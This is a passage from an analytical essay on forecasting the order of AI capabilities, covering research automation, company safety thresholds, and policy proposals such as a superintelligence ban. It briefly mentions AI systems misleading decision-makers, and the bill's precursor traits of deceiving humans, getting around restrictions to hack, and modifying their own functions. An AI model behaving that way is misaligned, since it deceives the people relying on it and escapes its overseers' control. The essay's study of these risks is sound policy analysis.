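Another difficulty is that the evidence conflicts on AI's research taste, which in the typical run of the restricted model already matched a median researcher's by September 2026. In August, Lifland and colleagues cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 equalled human experts at research taste on tasks with checkable answers. But when METR had AI models design tests for its own research in November, its researchers found none of the designs useful. If METR's result better reflects AI's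 research taste, Anthropic's speed-up has come mainly from faster coding and experimentation, and the restricted model implies that a shortage of chips should limit those gains.

### Research first or the whole economy first

Erdil has long doubted that AI research will be the first major activity AI transforms. In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, he and Matthew Barnett argued that most of AI's value would come from automating work across the economy, and much less from research and development. They co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work.

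They also argue that broad automation would already be changing the economy before AI could take over research completely. Research involves much more than abstract reasoning, since scientists also run equipment, manage long projects and coordinate with colleagues. By the time AI can do all of that well enough to replace them, it should be able to do many other jobs too.

AI research is the hardest case for this argument, since researchers work on computers and can measure many of their results, so Erdil relies on a different objection there. In the November discussion, he said he disagreed with Kokotajlo mainly about the "software-only singularity", the idea that AI could make enormous progress with a fixed stock of chips and roughly fixed real-world data. He described a version in which ten years of progress takes six months, and gave it a 10% to 20% chance within three years. Kokotajlo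 put the chance above 50%.

Ten years of progress in six months is 20 times the normal pace. Under Cotra's formula, if labour and computing power matter equally, reaching that pace takes 400 times as much research labour, which might be possible with very many fast copies of a good AI researcher. If labour counts for only a tenth and computing power for nine tenths, multiplying labour by 100 multiplies progress by only 100^0.1, or about 1.6, and no realistic amount of AI labour would be enough. The right weights are uncertain, and they could change as AI systems choose experiments that need fewer chips, which Lifland thought might make the takeoff faster.

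Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, much later than Kokotajlo's, but their views partly overlap. Patel put Erdil's probability of AI surpassing every human expert before 2029 at about 20%, so Erdil takes the research-first sequence seriously. His late median reflects what he expects if that sequence doesn't happen.

### Patel's change of mind

Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who hosted the discussion, had moved towards the research-first view two weeks earlier. At the start of 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November 13 he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

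Besides METR's study, Patel's reasons included reports from two AI companies. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI reported that its heaviest users among researchers went from using about $1,000 of AI coding help a day to more than $7,000 over the summer. These figures show a rapid change in how people work, but they are weaker evidence of results, because a researcher can spend seven times as much on AI without making seven times as many discoveries.

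His other main reason came from mathematics. OpenAI's AI had recently taken 88 hours to solve one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar reward. Patel argued that it had done this without the ability to ask deep new questions, and that AI research needs this ability even less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, but an AI company mainly wants to know whether a new method makes its models better. A system that keeps trying combinations of known ideas could therefore be extremely useful. As an example, he cited the AI researcher Sholto Douglas's view that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier, since many of the ideas behind it were already known.

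The comparison is reasonable, but checking an idea takes far more computing power in AI research than in mathematics. A computer can check many proofs with little computation, while a company may have to train a large model to find out whether a new training method works in one. Small trials need less computing power, but as the experiments on scaling showed, their results don't always carry over. AI researchers therefore have a reason to care about judgment even if they care little about theory, since someone has to decide which trials to use the chips for.

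Patel's order is also unusual because he doesn't expect AI to master ordinary office work first. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he answered a reader who used AI at work and saw nothing like the progress he described. Patel agreed that models are less productive because they still lack basic learning abilities, and he thought it naive to expect a system like GPT-6 to automate all white-collar work. AI might therefore be able to improve AI before it can learn a new job as an employee does, and the improved AI would then acquire that ability.

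The forecasts disagree about the order largely because they make different assumptions about what limits progress.

| Forecast | Expected order | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 survey | Simple physical and written tasks, then advanced mathematics, with AI research late | Apparently, that tasks people find hard are hard for AI |
| Lifland and colleagues | Coding, AI research, then all other cognitive work | Better research judgment can make up for scarce chips |
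| Patel | AI research, then expert work in every field | AI research is like the well-defined parts of mathematics |
| Erdil | Broad automation over many years, most likely without an early leap in research | Research can't speed up enormously without more chips and data |

### Checking the forecasts

None of these forecasters has a long track record. RAND's review found that the field lacks predictions whose outcomes are known, and that outsiders have done little to validate its most influential models. Estimates from surveys, markets and computing models have all shifted to earlier dates, which RAND took as a somewhat stronger signal than a shift in any one of them. But people with similar training in the same organisation, looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions. RAND recommended that independent groups test the models' assumptions, show how much the results depend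 on each, and compare predictions with outcomes as they come in.

Kokotajlo has one well-known success, a 2021 essay describing the next five years of AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* said it read like a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the period up to then. The blog's author helped write *AI 2027*, so this assessment isn't independent. People also tend to remember the forecasts that came true.

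In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario, *AI 2027*, and found that the quantities they had forecast were changing at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. At 65%, the scenario's takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Although most measures were behind the scenario, one of the most important was later found to be ahead of it. In November the group calculated from METR's study that AI was speeding up research by an amount the scenario didn't reach until five months later.

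A smaller set of predictions gives a better test of order because it covers very different kinds of work. In January 2026, Cotra chose an easier and a harder task in each of five fields, and gave AI about an 80% chance of managing each easier task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance for each harder one. Cotra's blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), published interim scores in August.

| Field | Easier task (80%) | Harder task (20%) |
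|---|---|---|
| Playing video games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: done | Match a practised top player at *Slay the Spire 2*: not done |
| Organising events | Plan a child's birthday party: unclear | Plan a wedding for 100 guests: far off |
| Making videos | A coherent four-minute story: close | A festival-quality short film: not done |
| Designing games | A simple two-hour visual novel: probably done | A ten-hour text adventure as good as the best: not done |
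| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad: done | Write a paper fit for a top journal: arguably done |

If the probabilities were right, about five of the ten tasks should be done by the end of December. By mid-August, between two and five were done, depending on how one counts the doubtful cases, so the total looks reasonable or slightly low. Cotra thought AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than predicted.

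The predicted order was less accurate. Cotra had thought that planning a birthday party would be much easier for AI than producing publishable mathematics. By August, AI had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, but nobody had documented an AI system planning a party from start to finish. AI has only arguably met the journal paper milestone, because several people doubted that it could explain its results well enough to write the paper alone.

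The party result may partly reflect a lack of interest, since few people would pay for the computing and set up the software just to show that AI can do it. That explanation doesn't work for weddings, because a capable AI planner would have plenty of customers. Cotra blamed AI's lack of reliability and judgment in long projects that involve other people. The ten tasks may also slightly overstate AI's abilities, because Cotra chose them partly for being easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI.

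## How safety rules and policy plans depend on the order

A company that is wrong about when its models could help someone make a pathogen may release a model without adequate safeguards. The largest AI companies try to avoid this with danger thresholds, levels of capability at which they commit to adding safeguards. Some lawmakers want to write similar thresholds into law. Such rules work best if dangerous capabilities arrive one at a time, and slowly enough for testers to anticipate them.

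### Thresholds and warning time

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy matches levels of capability to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The company's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes two of them. Under ASL-2, which covered all its models before Claude Opus 4, Anthropic trains a model to refuse dangerous requests and protects its weights (the numbers that make up the model) from opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 safeguards must withstand sophisticated attackers, though not governments. Anthropic defined the relevant ASL-3 threshold as the ability to significantly help "individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

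The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each area has a "High" threshold, which requires safeguards before release, and a "Critical" threshold, which also requires them during development. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Google DeepMind's testers set an alert threshold below each one to give the company time to respond.

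Separate thresholds make sense only if testers can measure the capabilities separately. Their advantage is that they let companies target safeguards precisely. Anthropic's ASL-3 filters, for example, monitor prompts and answers for a narrow class of information about CBRN weapons, so a biology student might run into them but a programmer shouldn't. If dangerous abilities in biology, hacking and AI research all arrived with one model, a company would need several sets of filters at once.

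Measures to protect a model's weights are useful whatever order capabilities arrive in, because a stolen model is dangerous whichever threshold it has crossed. One of Anthropic's measures limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. If the weights were 1,000 gigabytes and a thief could take only 5 gigabytes a day without anyone noticing, stealing them would take 200 days.

The rules also assume some warning. Suppose a company needs six months to build its safeguards and raises an alert when a model succeeds at 20% of a type of dangerous task. On METR's success curve, going from 20% to 50% takes two doublings of the time horizon. That is almost nine months at 131 days per doubling, or about seven at the faster pace METR reported in November 2026, so the company would finish in time. But on one of the tasks METR used to compare Claude Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6, released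 two and a half months later, success went from 0% to 100%, so an alert at 20% would have given no warning.

The dispute over emergent abilities showed that testers can get more warning by scoring each step of an attack separately. However, models sometimes learn a combination of skills before they pass tests of the individual skills.

### The first crossings

The table lists early cases in which each company treated a model as reaching a threshold, or an alert level below it. The cases come from company announcements and system cards, the technical reports that accompany new models.

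| Date | Model | Area | What the company concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | CBRN weapons | Could not rule out a crossing; added safeguards as a precaution |
| Mid-2025 | Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | Cybersecurity | Reached the alert threshold, but not the danger threshold |
| July 2025 | OpenAI's ChatGPT agent | Biology and chemistry | No definitive evidence of a crossing; treated as High as a precaution |
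| August 2025 | Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | CBRN weapons | Reached the alert threshold |
| February 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex | Cybersecurity | No definitive evidence of a crossing; treated as High as a precaution |

Google measured models crossing alert thresholds, and Anthropic and OpenAI acted because they could not be sure that their models were still below the danger threshold. No company in these cases measured a model crossing a danger threshold.

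Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 before determining whether the model had crossed the threshold that requires them. It had concluded that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need ASL-3, but warned that one of its next models might. Opus 4 then did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some tasks used as proxies for weapons work. Anthropic's policy requires the stronger safeguards unless the company has established that a model is far enough below the threshold. Anthropic also wanted to practise using the safeguards before it needed them, and it reserved the right to remove them if further tests showed that the model didn't need them.

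When a company takes a precaution depends on the quality of its tests as well as on its model. If two companies had identical models but only one had a test good enough to show that its model was below a capability threshold, the other would be the first to announce that its model had crossed the threshold. A cautious company would also announce a crossing earlier than a less cautious one with the same results.

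The order of the dates also differs between companies. OpenAI took its precaution in biology about seven months before the one in cybersecurity, while Google's models reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity before the one for CBRN weapons. The models were all trained in broadly similar ways, so the difference probably has more to do with where each company set its thresholds. Anthropic's policy had no formal threshold for cybersecurity when Opus 4 appeared, so biology had to come first. The dates strongly suggest that all three companies took the biological risk seriously by the summer of 2025, but they are poor evidence that AI became dangerous in biology before it became dangerous in hacking.

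Where the threshold is set matters even more for AI research. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold there roughly when it helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would. When OpenAI took its cybersecurity precaution over GPT-5.3-Codex, it judged that the model had not reached this level in AI research. By September 2026, according to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, OpenAI reported that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days, which sounds much closer to the threshold.

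One way to reach OpenAI's Critical threshold is to produce new generations of models five times as fast as in 2024 for several months. METR's main estimate for Anthropic in October 2026 was 1.9 times. The same capability could therefore come early or late in the sequence, depending on which threshold one uses.

Critics have also accused Anthropic of failing to define its next safety level. In 2023 the company promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. As *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* points out, the policy in force when Opus 4 came out did not publicly define ASL-4, though Anthropic announced that it had ruled out any need for it. A company can in principle rule out a level of capability before designing the matching safeguards, but outsiders can't check the claim well without knowing what those safeguards would be. The company also has less time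 to design them if the next capability arrives quickly.

### Advice to governments

The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 said that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably, and that tests before release don't reliably predict how a model will perform in real use. It called the result an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may adopt measures that don't work if they act early, but may be unprepared for harm if they wait for firm evidence. The report made no specific policy recommendations. It described several options, including layers of safeguards, so that no single failure is disastrous, and measures that make society more resilient, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

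Better forecasting would ease the dilemma, but even the hint method of van Adrichem and colleagues is least useful for a capability that nobody has seen before. Resilience measures don't depend on a forecast. For example, screening DNA orders makes a biological attack harder whether AI becomes good at biology next month or in five years.

RAND applies similar reasoning to US strategy. According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*, RAND advises the government to spend money now on keeping its options open, because so much about the path to superintelligence is unknown. Its suggestions include tools for verifying international agreements, better information on who has how much computing power, and emergency plans prepared in advance. The weakness of this approach is that options cost money and a government can't keep all of them open, so at some point it has to guess which capabilities will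 come first.

### Three paths

Forethought described three paths that AI might take, to show how much such a guess would change what is worth doing.

| Path | What happens | What to prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Silent intelligence explosion | AI has modest effects until a breakthrough sets off rapid self-improvement | Automated safety research, and perhaps a coordinated slowdown |
| Turbocharged economy | AI agents speed up many industries and sciences, and an intelligence explosion starts later | Legal and technical rules for roughly human-level agents, and protection against concentrated power |
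| Better collective reasoning first | AI changes how people find information, make decisions and coordinate, before powerful agents arrive | Ways to tell which AI tools are trustworthy, and ambitious plans for cooperation |

On the silent path, superintelligence would arrive in a world with much the same institutions as today's. Most other preparation could wait, because superintelligent systems could help with it. On the economic path, different people might be in power by the time superintelligence arrived. Some people would have become extraordinarily rich while many others had lost their jobs, and governments might be struggling to keep up with industry. Plans that rely on today's politics would be out of date. If better reasoning came first, decision-makers would understand their situation much better than anyone does now, unless the AI systems they relied on were misleading them.

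Many people who plan for AI focus on something like the silent path. Forethought thought this path received too much attention, partly because it is easier to picture than a world that AI has already transformed. It also argued that people today have a particular advantage in working on the earliest changes, because these are easier to predict and nobody later will be able to work on them. Later problems can be handled by people in the future, who will probably have a great deal of AI labour. Forethought conceded that some later problems need early preparation, and it was more confident that the order matters than about what the order will be.

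Events in 2026 fit parts of all three paths. AI was doing a rapidly growing share of AI research while its effect on national productivity was still small, as on the silent path. GovAI adds that only thousands of people work on frontier AI research, and because AI systems are easy to copy, automating the work could add the equivalent of millions more. But this automation was not silent, because the companies published figures on it and members of Congress reacted. AI had also begun to match professional forecasters, the sort of ability the third path needs early. Forecasts are only one part of collective reasoning, though, and nobody has shown that governments make better decisions because of them.

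### Changing the order

Forethought also proposed trying to change the order. If superintelligence is easier to handle in a world with good tools for reasoning and cooperation, funders could invest in those tools and speed up their adoption. They could also invest less in technologies that lead more directly to superintelligence, or slow their adoption.

It is hard to bring one capability forward relative to another if AI's abilities all rise together. Suppose a system needs a score of 160 on Epoch AI's capabilities index to help governments negotiate, and 174 to automate AI research (both numbers are invented). At 14 points a year, the negotiating tool arrives a year before automated research. If funders try to speed up the tool by building better general models, and progress doubles to 28 points a year, both capabilities arrive sooner but the gap shrinks to six months. The investment would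 leave governments less time to use the tool before AI research is automated.

If the funders pay for a specialised harness that makes an existing model negotiate as well as one that scores 7 points higher, the tool arrives six months earlier. Automated research still arrives when it would have anyway, so the gap between them grows to eighteen months.

Benchmark evidence is mixed on which case is more realistic. The strong general factor suggests that an advance in general models would also help with AI research, but the unusual profile of Anthropic's models suggests that a company's choices can widen or narrow some gaps.

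Forecasting is a more encouraging example, because hobbyists' harnesses seem to have improved AI forecasts a good deal at little cost. Spending on such harnesses probably does little to speed up AI research. The proposal therefore looks most promising for harnesses, specialised data and help with adoption, and least promising for anything that requires a better general model. Even the most promising uses might backfire, since an AI company could use better planning and coordination tools to speed up its own research.

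Speeding up adoption may offer the most room to get benefits sooner. If a ministry takes three years to start using a forecasting system that already works, cutting the delay to one year brings the benefit forward by two years without any new capability.

### A list of precursor traits

Law can also change the order by holding a capability back. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently ban superintelligence in the United States. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that some employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill but that it was unlikely to pass Congress.

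The Sanders bill defines superintelligence in two ways, according to Stan (2026) in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. A system qualifies if it beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks. Dropping "match" means that systems would qualify later, perhaps by years for some tasks. "Most domains" has the same weakness as the scales of levels, because whether a system qualifies depends on how the domains are divided.

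A government that waited for a system to meet this definition would probably act too late, so the bill also bans systems with any "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in a libertarian magazine, says this means anything that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six such characteristics, including the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and to get around restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) names three more: helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

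The one-trait rule makes the order of arrival very important. If three of the traits arrived in years 1, 2 and 4, the ban would apply from year 1, whereas a rule that required all three would apply only from year 4. The one-trait rule gives more protection if the first trait leads quickly to the others. If it doesn't, the law spends years banning systems that might be useful and fairly safe. The traits also seem likely to arrive at very different times. Poker programs that bluff, which have existed for years, arguably already have the capacity to deceive humans.

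Reason objects that the law would cover today's AI. When the sponsors announced the bill, they said that current models could hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI, both of which are on their list. It is debatable whether AI that doubles the pace of research "greatly" accelerates it, but the bill also covers systems that merely automate research. Reckless violations, as well as intentional ones, would carry up to twenty years in prison.

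The sponsors might accept part of this, since they want to pause the most advanced development anyway. The bill would pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set rules. That is about thirty times the compute OpenAI used for the largest GPT-3 model in 2020. A compute limit is much easier to check than a list of traits, but it becomes a worse guide to danger as better algorithms and harnesses produce more capable systems with the same compute.

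The new department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to carry out unauthorised cyberattacks. Removal is feasible if hacking is a separate skill. If hacking depends on the same abilities as ordinary programming, a developer may be able to train a model to refuse to hack, but the model would still have the underlying ability.

By November Casar was calling for a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI. He posted the slogan "Ban RSI" the day after METR published its estimate for Anthropic. A ban on this one capability would be a direct attempt to change the order in which capabilities arrive, by holding back AI research while medicine and other uses went ahead. It would need a definition of recursive self-improvement, which the original bill lacks. Nearly every AI company uses AI to write code, so lawmakers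 would have to decide how much help from AI counts as self-improvement.

### Capability and power

In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that any capability threshold deserves this much attention. They distinguish capability, the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly, from power, the ability to change the world. A system has the same capabilities wherever it runs, but people decide how much power to give it. For example, an AI system might be able to plan excellent medical experiments but not replace a medical researcher, because society won't let it experiment on patients.

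"AGI Is Not a Milestone", by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, contrasts AGI with the atomic bomb. Nobody could doubt that the first nuclear test had succeeded, and the weapon changed the world almost at once. They expect no such moment for AI, because its effects depend on companies developing products, training workers and reorganising themselves. These changes took decades with electricity and computing. They also expect industries to make these changes at very different times, so the order in which AI changes the economy could differ from the order in which it gains capabilities. They think policymakers should worry less about the next capability threshold and more about whether people adopt AI safely.

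AI's small effect on productivity in 2026 fits this argument well, but the argument is less convincing for harms that need only a few users. A new industrial process changes the economy after thousands of firms adopt it, while one small group might be enough to release a pathogen. Anthropic wrote its CBRN threshold with such people in mind. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic said the company's modelling suggested that someone might be able to use a model to help make something like COVID or a more dangerous flu.

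The distinction between capability and power still matters in these cases, because an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as advice, and governments can restrict some of those. But Narayanan and Kapoor also stress that AI capabilities spread quickly, and in 2025 they estimated that Chinese companies were at most 6 to 12 months behind American ones. If they are right, safeguards at the leading company give the world only about that long to prepare before another developer has a similar model, perhaps with weaker safeguards or with weights that anyone can download.

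Slow adoption also offers little protection in AI research, where a capability can take effect once a few companies use it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect limits on computing power, data and new ideas to keep AI from speeding up its own development indefinitely. They accept that they might be wrong and that self-improvement could then have some sudden effects, so they want early-warning systems for it. They argue that a definition of AGI would not serve as one, because a system could meet the definition while being far from able to improve itself, or could improve itself without meeting the definition.
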